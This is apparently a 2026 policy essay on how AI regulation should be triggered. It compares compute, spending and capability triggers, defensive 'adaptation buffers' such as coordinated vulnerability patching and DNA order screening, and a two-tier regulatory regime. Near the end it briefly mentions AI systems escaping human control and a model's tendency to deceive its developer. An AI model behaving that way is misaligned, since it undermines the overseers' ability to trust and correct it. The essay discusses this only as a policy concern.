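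The effect of removing a model also depends on how many people must misuse it to cause serious harm. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model, and removing it from popular sites stops 900 of them. If each would have made sexual images of one person, removal prevents 90% of the harm. If the main danger is an attack by the ten most skilled and determined people, and all ten find a copy elsewhere, removal prevents none of it. Hacking involves both kinds of danger, since many amateurs can do damage but the worst attacks may come from a few experts. Biological misuse looks closer to the second kind, so removal from popular sites would give less protection even if it stopped most casual users.

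### Cases C, D and E

C could publish its open-weight model on Hugging Face, on its own website and on ModelScope, a Chinese hosting site set up by Alibaba. A country with authority over Hugging Face could bar the site from listing the model without a test record. C might provide one to reach Hugging Face's 18 million users, even if it ignored the same demand from a foreign government. But C could publish elsewhere, and once the weights were available, other people could upload altered copies or run the model at home. The country could still stop local companies from running C's model for customers, which would make casual misuse harder.

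D is easier to reach because it sells its cyber app openly. An app store can ask for a test result, a cloud provider can suspend D's account, and a payment company can refuse to process its sales. If D sells through its own website, the store has no role. The greater risk may be that a nervous company cuts off a legitimate security product because its description mentions hacking. D would need a quick appeal, since losing its cloud account for a month could put it out of business. If D's founders ran the same model on their own chips and only for their own use, these companies would have little chance of noticing.

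E would probably cooperate with a host that asked it to restrict its biology model, because E is a university with a reputation to protect and can identify many of the researchers who want access. The host could ask for an expert review before release and limit downloads to confirmed institutions. A reviewer with biological expertise, rather than the host, should judge whether the model is dangerous. The university could still post the weights on its own servers if no law stopped it.

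## Preparing defences before a capability spreads

Model hosts and app stores can slow the spread of a dangerous model, but a determined person will probably still find a copy. Developer, compute and capability triggers can also delay wide access to a capability but can't prevent it for good. Some researchers therefore want governments to use the delay to make the capability less harmful, for example by repairing hospital networks or making it harder to buy the materials for a biological weapon. For dangerous models behind the frontier, Ball and Ramakrishnan similarly put the most trust in making infrastructure harder to attack.

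### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time it takes widely available models to catch up with leading ones. During that time, governments know what criminals will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it. She is responding to people who want to keep models with these capabilities away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding weights and building in safeguards.

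She objects that they are trying to control a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, which becomes cheaper to reach every year. She imagines a world where a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium. Inspectors would begin with enrichment plants and end up watching anyone who owned a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that real nuclear controls have been at least somewhat enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck.

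Toner supports some delay, including the current practice of keeping the newest models private for months or years, because it gives societies more time to prepare before a capability spreads. Better forecasts also give them more time, since preparation can start earlier. She limits her argument to misuse and is much less confident that societies could adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

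*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller account of what preparation involves. It traces harm through five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Most AI rules act on the first two steps. Adaptation means assuming that both will happen and working to avoid the harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage. The table gives the paper's examples for attacks on infrastructure, with Toner's suggestions for biology sorted into the same categories.

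| Aim | Attack on a hospital network | Release of a dangerous virus |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the use | International agreements to prosecute attackers; better detection of intrusions | Screening of DNA orders |
| Defend against it | AI-assisted cyber defence; networks for sharing information | Disease monitoring; stockpiles of protective equipment |
| Remedy the damage | Backup systems; rapid repair plans; compensation | Rapid production of vaccines and treatments |

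### From a warning to a repair

The process starts when a leading developer tests a new model and finds a dangerous capability. The developer tells the government and the people who can fix the weaknesses it could be used to exploit, and may let them use the model before anyone else. Those weaknesses are then fixed, and everyone who depends on the affected systems installs the fixes. By the time cheap models with the same capability arrive, most of the attacks they make possible no longer work.

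A large developer can do more than share such findings early. Pilz and colleagues note that it can also defend others directly, because it has a better model than the attackers and enough chips to run many copies. But it may not do so unprompted, so governments may have to pay for the work. A defensive system might also need legal permission to act inside sensitive networks.

Anthropic tried this in April 2026, when it gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software. By late May they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found using an older model on an earlier version. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations.

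Open-source software, which often depends on volunteers, has gained much less. Anthropic's (2026) dashboard listed 37,966 possible flaws on 2 November. The company had reported 5,087 of them to the software's maintainers and knew of fixes for 629, about 12% of those reported. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review by a security company, counted only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September. On either count, most of the reported flaws were still open seven months after the project began.

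The delay comes mainly from the human work of confirming each finding, then writing and testing a fix. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report more slowly. Reports can also waste maintainers' time. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities and rated six more as low severity.

OpenAI's Daybreak programme also gives approved defenders access to its models with fewer restrictions. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes the two levels the programme has had since August. Blue is for general defensive work, and Red is for authorised research that includes building attacks. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reported in June that human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 findings from the company's scanning tool as fixed. OpenAI did not break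 these down by severity, so the figure is hard to compare with Anthropic's.

Patch the Planet, the part of Daybreak for open-source software, pays security experts to check findings and prepare fixes before they go to maintainers. By 25 October it had 1,995 findings, 679 written patches and 466 accepted patches, according to Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026). The accepted patches equal 23% of findings, about twice Anthropic's share. The two programmes count differently, so this is only weak evidence that sending a patch with the warning helps. Patching quickly also introduced faults. A review of more than 130 merged changes found 21 new ones, though none broke a security protection.

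Early access is still narrow. Fernholz reports in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* that OpenAI puts the number of Daybreak participants only in the "thousands". One participant told him he had joined by uploading a photo of his driving licence, so the vetting may also fail to keep out a patient criminal.

### Patches that nobody installs

Publishing a patch can help attackers target hospitals that haven't installed it, because they can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Google has found at least one operation that turns new patches into working attacks without human help, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026).

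The number of patches has also risen sharply. Microsoft issued more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026 by mid-November, compared with about 100 a month the year before, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Hackaday suggests starting with the flaws that attackers are known to use, which were about 200 of the roughly 95,000 catalogued this year. A small hospital could manage that many, but it would be waiting to fix each flaw until someone else had been attacked.

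The best-documented case concerns PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. Researchers using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol began checking it on 30 July and found a way to exploit a serious flaw on 11 August, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026). The patches came out 71 days later, on 21 October, but Amazon had already recorded attempts to exploit the flaw on 17 October, according to Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026). In November, details of a Java flaw found by the same research firm also leaked early, according to Hackaday. A warning has to reach enough people to get a flaw fixed, but each additional person told makes a leak more likely.

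Installation slowed quickly. About 4.3 million PHP services switched to a safe version on each of the first two days after the release, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). By 26 October the daily figure had fallen to about 346,000, according to IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell*. By 30 October, 12.4 million services had switched and 29.6 million had not, according to Entrevue's *PHP Vulnerabilities* (2026). The 29.6 million is probably too high, because these counts rely on the version numbers that servers report, and some systems receive a fix without a new number. But about 24 million services ran versions so old that the PHP developers offered no ready-made update. Their owners would have to move to a newer version, which can break a website, or apply the fix to the source code themselves.

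PHP's developers had also known about the underlying flaw since 2024, but they didn't at first see it as dangerous and couldn't agree on how to fix it without breaking other software. The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). This supports a common objection to relying on buffers, that people may be warned and still not act. OpenAI has promised $1 billion worth of access to its models over six months to help essential services and poorly funded organisations, but this would not pay for the engineer who replaces a hospital's old server.

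### Lead time against defence time

Whether a buffer is long enough depends on the lead time, the delay before defenders hear of the capability, and the time their defence takes.

unprotected time = warning delay + defence time − lead time

The table assumes a one-month warning delay and lags of three and nine months, the ends of the measured range given earlier. The defence times are illustrative.

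| Defence | Time it takes | Unprotected time with a 3-month lead | Unprotected time with a 9-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A software company fixes its product and updates customers automatically | 3 months | 1 month | None |
| A hospital replaces software that no longer gets updates | 12 months | 10 months | 4 months |
| A country develops and distributes a new vaccine | 24 months | 22 months | 16 months |

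Six more months of lead time would protect the software company completely, cut the hospital's exposure by more than half, and cut the country's by only about a quarter. Delay therefore helps most when a defence takes months rather than years to put in place.

The lead may also be shorter than it looks. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding software flaws. If he is right, attackers may have had much of this capability before the defenders' head start began. AISI's tests on simulated networks suggest that Mythos did have a lead in carrying out long attacks, a different skill. Toner adds that someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving no buffer.

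### Biology and the screening of DNA orders

In the July reply that Anthropic published, Amodei wrote that defending against a weaponised virus would take several years even in the best case, an effort like Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. He fears that attackers using future models would be much faster. The trial with novices found no clear benefit from mid-2025 models, but the asymmetry he describes is plausible. Pilz and colleagues similarly doubt that even a very capable protein model could easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model.

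Some defences can start before anyone knows which virus to expect. Toner suggests stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks and developing drugs that work against many viruses. Governments can also make the virus harder to build. The most specific measure for this is screening orders for synthetic DNA.

Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order. Companies that screen orders compare each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins. If one matches, they check who the customer is and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it before shipping the order. The check works the same way whether the customer got the idea from A's model, a copy of C's or a textbook.

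Governments have relied more on indirect pressure than on a general duty to screen orders for synthetic DNA. President Biden's 2023 order on AI led to a framework under which scientists with federal funding would buy only from suppliers that screened. The framework did not bind suppliers that sold only to privately funded customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and told officials that May to revise or replace the framework. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed compulsory screening as part of a Biotech Act, which needed the approval of the Parliament and the member states to become law.

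Screening has gaps even where it is compulsory. A buyer can split an order among several companies, use a supplier in a country without such rules, or make short pieces of DNA on a benchtop machine. A newly designed sequence may not resemble anything on the list, which matters for a model like E's. A good rule would also cover benchtop machines and let suppliers compare suspicious orders. Pilz and colleagues suggest controls on laboratory equipment as well.

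These measures may not be enough for a capability that strongly favours attackers. Pilz and colleagues advise governments to watch for such capabilities and to plan, before they appear, how to restrict their spread. Toner is more sceptical of long-term restrictions, but she admits that adaptation might fail if AI advances very quickly or several new threats arrive together.

### What this requires of a trigger

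Preparing defences before a capability spreads depends on early reports from whoever reaches it first, which favours regulating leading developers and giving them strong reporting duties. The reports would have to explain what the model can do, how sure the developer is and which systems are exposed, and the government would have to pass the useful parts on to defenders. The voluntary American review gives the government up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners get it. PHP's repair took more than twice as long, so reporting should start when a developer finds the capability, even if release is months away.

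A could report its findings and give hospitals' software suppliers early access. B's reports on internal use might be more useful, and a rule triggered by research spending could require them where SB 53 doesn't.

This plan requires no new duties for C or D. C's release would end the buffer for the capabilities in its model, and the damage would depend on how much defenders had already repaired. D's cyber app could help if hospitals used it to find their own weaknesses.

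E is the hardest case because its narrow model might be the first with a dangerous capability. In that case, reports from frontier developers would give no warning. The remaining safeguard would be a duty on companies that sell DNA and laboratory equipment. A law about AI developers would not cover those companies, whichever trigger it used.

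## Combining a frontier tier with capability-triggered rules

A two-tier regime would use the early reports both to help defenders prepare and to work out what a regulator should look for in cheaper models. Leading developers would form a frontier tier, with heavy duties to search for unfamiliar dangers. When one of them found a dangerous capability, a public body would write a simple test for it, and anyone whose model showed the same capability would join a baseline tier with much lighter duties.

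A two-tier regime answers part of Ball and Ramakrishnan's case against capability triggers. They doubt that lawmakers can define dangerous properties while experts still disagree about them, especially since these may emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. They also expect a capability trigger to discourage developers from investigating their own models. Under two tiers, the size of the developers who do the investigating determines whether the law covers them, regardless of what they find. The baseline tier deals only with capabilities that someone has already observed.

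### How a finding at the frontier becomes a rule

No legislature has enacted the whole sequence, though some of its parts exist.

| Step | Who acts | What the law has now |
|---|---|---|
| Test new models, including those used only in-house, and report dangerous capabilities | Leading developers | Partly in force. The EU requires evaluations of systemic-risk models, and California requires large frontier developers to summarise their assessments of risks from internal use. |
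| Confirm the finding, define the capability and write a cheap test | A public body | Partly in force. The NSA has a classified cyber benchmark for voluntary reviews, and the European Commission may add benchmarks to its criteria. |
| Carry out baseline duties | Developers, hosts and deployers of any model with the capability | In force for sexual images of real people, through the EU's ban. Only proposed for hacking and biology. |
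| Review the duties and end them when defences make them unnecessary | The public body | Only proposed |

The EU can designate a model below its compute threshold, which comes close to the third step, but designation triggers all the systemic-risk duties and applies to one model at a time.

Suppose A finds that its new model can take over a simulated company network without human help. A sends the regulator a record of the attack. Government testers repeat the attack, then write a legal definition that specifies the user's skill, the comparison date and the other elements of a capability trigger. They also look for a short test, perhaps five of the 32 steps, that predicts the result of the full test. They can check it on A's older models, because a good short test should separate the models that can't complete the full attack from the one that can. Since the short test will sometimes be wrong,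 a developer who disputes the result should be able to get the full test at public expense.

For this capability, the baseline duties might be to:

- tell the regulator that the model has the capability, and name a contact
- keep a test record that hosts and customers can check
- verify customers' identities when running the model for them, and cut off anyone who uses it for an attack
- give the regulator and defenders 30 days with the model before publishing its weights

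A developer in the baseline tier would not need a risk framework, a yearly audit or reports on its internal governance. A hospital that used the model to find weaknesses in its own network would only have to keep outsiders from accessing the model.

### Entry to and exit from the baseline tier

The baseline duties should start before cheap models with the capability arrive, which leaves little time. If a leading developer takes one month to report a finding, the regulator takes four months to list the capability, and other developers get three months to comply, the duties begin eight months after the discovery. That is one month early if the cheap models arrive nine months after the discovery, but five months late if they arrive after three.

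Ordinary American rulemaking would probably take longer. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of a plan that OpenAI published in June, Khan (2026) points out that an agency revising binding requirements has to give notice, take comments and justify each change. If this took 18 months instead of four, the duties would start 13 months late in the better case and 19 in the worse. A statute could therefore let the regulator list a capability provisionally for six months while it takes comments. Because a provisional listing could turn out to be wrong, it might carry only the duties to notify and keep records.

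The regime also needs a way to identify dangers that leading developers don't find first. E's biology model could be one. Universities, government laboratories and DNA suppliers should be able to ask the regulator to assess a capability, much as the EU's scientific panel can alert the Commission to a model.

To remove a capability from the list because defences have improved, the regulator has to measure those defences. For hacking, it could run the listed attack every year against networks set up like those of ordinary hospitals, and remove the capability if the attack failed two years in a row. Having a patch available would not be enough, because many organisations are slow to install patches, as the PHP case showed.

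A capability may also become so common that the duties no longer make much difference, even though the attacks still work. The regulator might reasonably end the duties then too, but it should say why, because hospitals would otherwise assume the danger had passed. Each listing should expire after two years unless the regulator renews it with new evidence. Without an expiry date, an understaffed agency would keep old duties in force by never reviewing them.

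### What the 2026 proposals would do

None of the main American plans from the summer of 2026 has a baseline tier for small developers. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* and Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, the two company blueprints, date from June. Hassabis set out his own plan in July, as head of Google DeepMind, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* in August. The table also includes the cautious exception that Ball and Ramakrishnan allow in a note to their 2025 paper.

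| Proposal | Trigger | Who is covered | Main duty | Small developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARI | A model with at least 10^26 FLOP and $100 million spent on training in the past year | A handful of large developers | A safety framework that meets federal standards, with government examiners checking it | No duties |
| OpenAI | The "most capable" models, and capability thresholds that the plan leaves open | Frontier developers | Government evaluation before release, and periodic outside assessments | No duties intended, but the line is undefined |
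| Google | 10^26 FLOP at first, then a capability standard | Any company that has developed a frontier model | A published framework, a yearly audit and a declaration before each major release | Existing law only, unless their model meets the standard |
| Hassabis | Scores on benchmarks that a standards body keeps updating | Any organisation with a frontier model, in any country | Review up to 30 days before release, voluntary at first | Exempt unless their model reaches frontier scores |
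| Ball and Ramakrishnan's exception | A model that clearly shows a highly dangerous capability or propensity | Any developer | Not specified | No exemption specified |

ARI and Google would both start with a compute threshold and later replace it with a capability-based definition. Google's definition would cover any model that can meaningfully help with cyberattacks, or give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, regardless of how it compares with the leading models. If D, the two-person startup, built a cheap model three years from now that met this standard, D would count as a frontier developer and need a published framework and a yearly audit. Google probably doesn't intend this, since it says it wants existing law to govern less capable models. But its plan would gradually become a pure capability trigger that imposes the heaviest duties.

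Hassabis's plan avoids that problem because last year's scores would stop qualifying as the leading models improved. But a model could then leave the regime without becoming any safer, as it could under a compute threshold that moves with the largest training run.

OpenAI's plan is the hardest to apply to the five cases. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models but not block them, and a developer could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. The June plan applies capability thresholds only to frontier developers, although OpenAI's call in September for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" sounds like a capability trigger. Khan argues that the plan's effect on startups depends on where the threshold is and who pays for compliance. Until Congress settles both, the required audits and evaluations could add costs for any startup trying to enter the frontier tier.

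ARI's plan would address B most fully. It has no revenue test and treats internal use as deployment, so it would cover B if the lab spent at least $100 million of its $2 billion budget on training. B would also have to report every three months on how far AI had taken over the lab's research. Under the plan, the regulator would eventually adopt a capability-based definition, but only to identify frontier models.

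The plans also differ in whether a state could add the missing baseline tier. Under ARI's plan, a federal duty would replace a state requirement only if it covered the same conduct and was at least as protective, so states could still make rules for C, D and E. OpenAI's plan would have Congress override state laws on the same frontier risks. Khan warns that Congress could override those laws quickly, while the tests and auditors meant to replace them would take years to put in place.

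Ball and Ramakrishnan's exception comes closest to a baseline tier, because it could apply to any developer. It covers capabilities and also propensities, which are things a model tends to do, such as deceiving its developer. A test of whether a user can make the model attack a network would not detect a propensity like that. Ball and Ramakrishnan advise caution because experts still disagree about what would count as evidence. A two-tier regime could start with capabilities that testers can already measure and leave propensities to the frontier tier, where examiners can study a model over months.

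Other plans focus on testing the leading models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a federal agency that can block a release from the start, while OpenAI's Sam Altman has proposed a US-led international forum that would certify countries and companies. Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill in July to set up pre-deployment tests for frontier models, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, cites a Bloomberg report that White House officials were reviewing a proposal similar to Hassabis's, also modelled on FINRA, the American brokers' regulator.

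### The five cases side by side

In the table, a developer enters the frontier tier if it spends $1 billion a year on research or has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The baseline tier uses the sample cyber trigger. A question mark means the answer depends on unsettled facts or wording.

| Case | $1 billion spending trigger | SB 53 | EU AI Act | Cyber trigger alone | Two-tier regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
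| A, large API seller | Yes | Yes, heavier duties | Yes | Yes? | Frontier tier |
| B, internal-only lab | Yes? | Yes, lighter duties | No? | Yes? | Frontier tier |
| C, foreign open-weight firm | No? | No | Yes? | Not yet? | Baseline tier from about April 2027? |
| D, two-person startup | No | No | No? | Yes? | Baseline tier? |
| E, university biology group | No | No | No? | No | No? |

B clearly falls in the frontier tier because of its model's compute, so the regulator doesn't have to work out how much of B's budget counts as research. The regulator would also know that B exists, which a capability trigger alone can't ensure.

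For C and D, the two-tier regime produces the same results as the cyber trigger alone, and its advantage is that the duties are lighter. C's date assumes that the list starts with the attack in the sample trigger. If a regulator had started listing capabilities in 2025, C's current model might already be in the baseline tier.

The combination also avoids a puzzle that Ball and Ramakrishnan raise about compute thresholds. If a developer uses a large, regulated model to invent a more efficient design, then trains a small model with that design, should the small model be covered too? In a two-tier regime, nobody has to trace where the design came from, because a small model with a listed capability is in the baseline tier anyway.

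No design in the table covers E, and none would until somebody used the second route to list a biology capability. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose a scheme that would apply sooner. It places each AI system in one of three access tiers by its highest rating on any of four scales, one of which is how serious the consequences could be in the system's field. A biological design tool would therefore belong in a higher tier than a general model of equal ability. The public could not download models in the top tier. The scheme could restrict E's model before anyone had shown it to be dangerous, but it could also restrict many harmless research tools.

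### A list that only grows

Regulators have little to gain from removing a capability from the list, since people would blame them for any later attack that used it. If they listed two capabilities a year and never removed any, the list would have 20 after ten years. At $20,000 a test, checking one model for all of them would cost $400,000. If each listing lasted three years on average, the list would level off at six capabilities, and checking a model would cost $120,000. Developers could also test only for relevant dangers, so D would check its app for hacking and ignore biology.

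ARI's plan would end the whole regime after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Until then, the regulator could add areas of risk but not summarily remove any, and it could not lower the margin of safety its standards require. These restrictions suit a frontier tier, where the areas are as broad as "offensive cyber capability", but in a baseline tier they would produce the kind of list critics fear, one that is easier to lengthen than to shorten.

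Expiry dates address the objection fairly well for hacking. They work less well for biology because defences against a new virus take years to build, so the regulator might have to renew a listing repeatedly. Developers of biology tools would then have good reason to treat the listing as permanent.

### How a small developer would know

D's founders may not realise that a law about dangerous AI applies to their app, and a little extra training could bring the app into the baseline tier. Testing C's original model would only partly help. Toh and Jain argue that evaluating a published model gives little information about the versions other people make from it. They cite researchers who undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing.

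The regulator can allow for this by testing C's model with its safeguards off. If the model still can't complete the attack, people who merely compress it or strip its safeguards shouldn't have to test again. But C's result doesn't cover skills that D adds. The duty to test could therefore depend on facts the developer knows, such as whether it trained the model on hacking, advertised it for that purpose, or received a notice from a host or the regulator. A developer who ran the official test honestly should not face a fine if the result later proves wrong.

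With those limits, most businesses would have fair notice. Anonymous hobbyists might not, and the regulator would struggle to find them anyway.

### What a test gives away

Criminals would learn little from a public hacking test that security researchers haven't already published, but publishing questions about making a virus more infectious could be dangerous. Hassabis wants the standards body to write tests that developers never see, though for a different reason, because developers could otherwise tailor their models to the questions. A regulator could publish its definition of a capability, keep the questions secret and run the test on its own computers, telling the developer only whether the model has the capability.

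Even yes-or-no answers could help a malicious developer, who could submit 50 slightly different versions of a model and learn which changes made it more dangerous. The regulator would therefore have to verify identities and limit attempts. Small developers would also have to accept results they couldn't inspect, and a startup that disputed a secret result would need an independent reviewer with clearance. Khan notes that using classified intelligence and weapons expertise in evaluations requires clearances and data-sharing arrangements that don't yet exist in usable form.

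Secrecy doesn't solve the problem for open-weight models. If hosts have to check whether a model is listed, criminals can use the same list to find which free models are worth downloading. If the regulator waits before naming a model, hosts can't act on it in the meantime. The objection succeeds here, and lawmakers would have to decide whether the hosts' help is worth the publicity.

### Leading firms and the rules for their rivals

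In a two-tier regime, when a leading lab discovers a dangerous capability, its cheaper competitors can take on new duties. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that companies that might benefit from weak oversight can't be allowed to write their own rules. In a two-tier regime, those companies might also benefit from strict oversight of others. A lab could define a capability so broadly that many small models have it, or favour a test that gives credit for the filters on a hosted service. OpenAI's plan would have evaluators consider a system's safeguards, which is reasonable for a hosted product but favours it over an open model with the same abilities.

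Several of the plans would give the labs a say. The regulator Google proposes would have industry representatives on its board, and under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would develop some of its measurements with frontier developers. Khan warns that an agency that keeps updating its standards remains open to influence from whoever has the most technical skill. The board in Hassabis's plan would have an independent majority and include open-source representatives, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

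A stronger protection is to require the public body to reproduce each finding and write the test itself. The lab that reported the capability should also have to meet the baseline duties, so that it can't impose a burden on others that it escapes itself. Khan thinks that, with about five frontier labs, having the government assess them could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors. But these protections depend on having enough staff. A centre with $10 million a year would have to rely heavily on the labs' own tests, and the objection would then hold.

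### Models from other countries

Hassabis would apply his tests to models from any country, open or closed, but C's model is a year behind and would probably not reach frontier scores. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* questions why foreign companies would submit to American approval. Hassabis offers access to the American market as an incentive, and Altman's forum would rely on access to both markets and leading models. Neither incentive gives a government much influence over a firm that gives its weights away.

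Once the weights of C's model are public, the regulator can assess it under the baseline tier without C's cooperation. The regulator can download the weights, run the test and put duties on domestic hosts and on companies that run the model for customers. OpenAI's plan would bar federal agencies from using unevaluated frontier systems, and Congress could extend that ban to every unevaluated model in the baseline tier.

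None of this would stop C from publishing the weights, or stop someone abroad from using a copy to attack an American hospital. The reply therefore fails where the danger is greatest, and changing the trigger would not fix this. Preventing the release would require an agreement with C's government. If C is Chinese, the United States and China would first have to agree on where to negotiate, since China has called for a global AI organisation open to all countries instead of one led by the United States.
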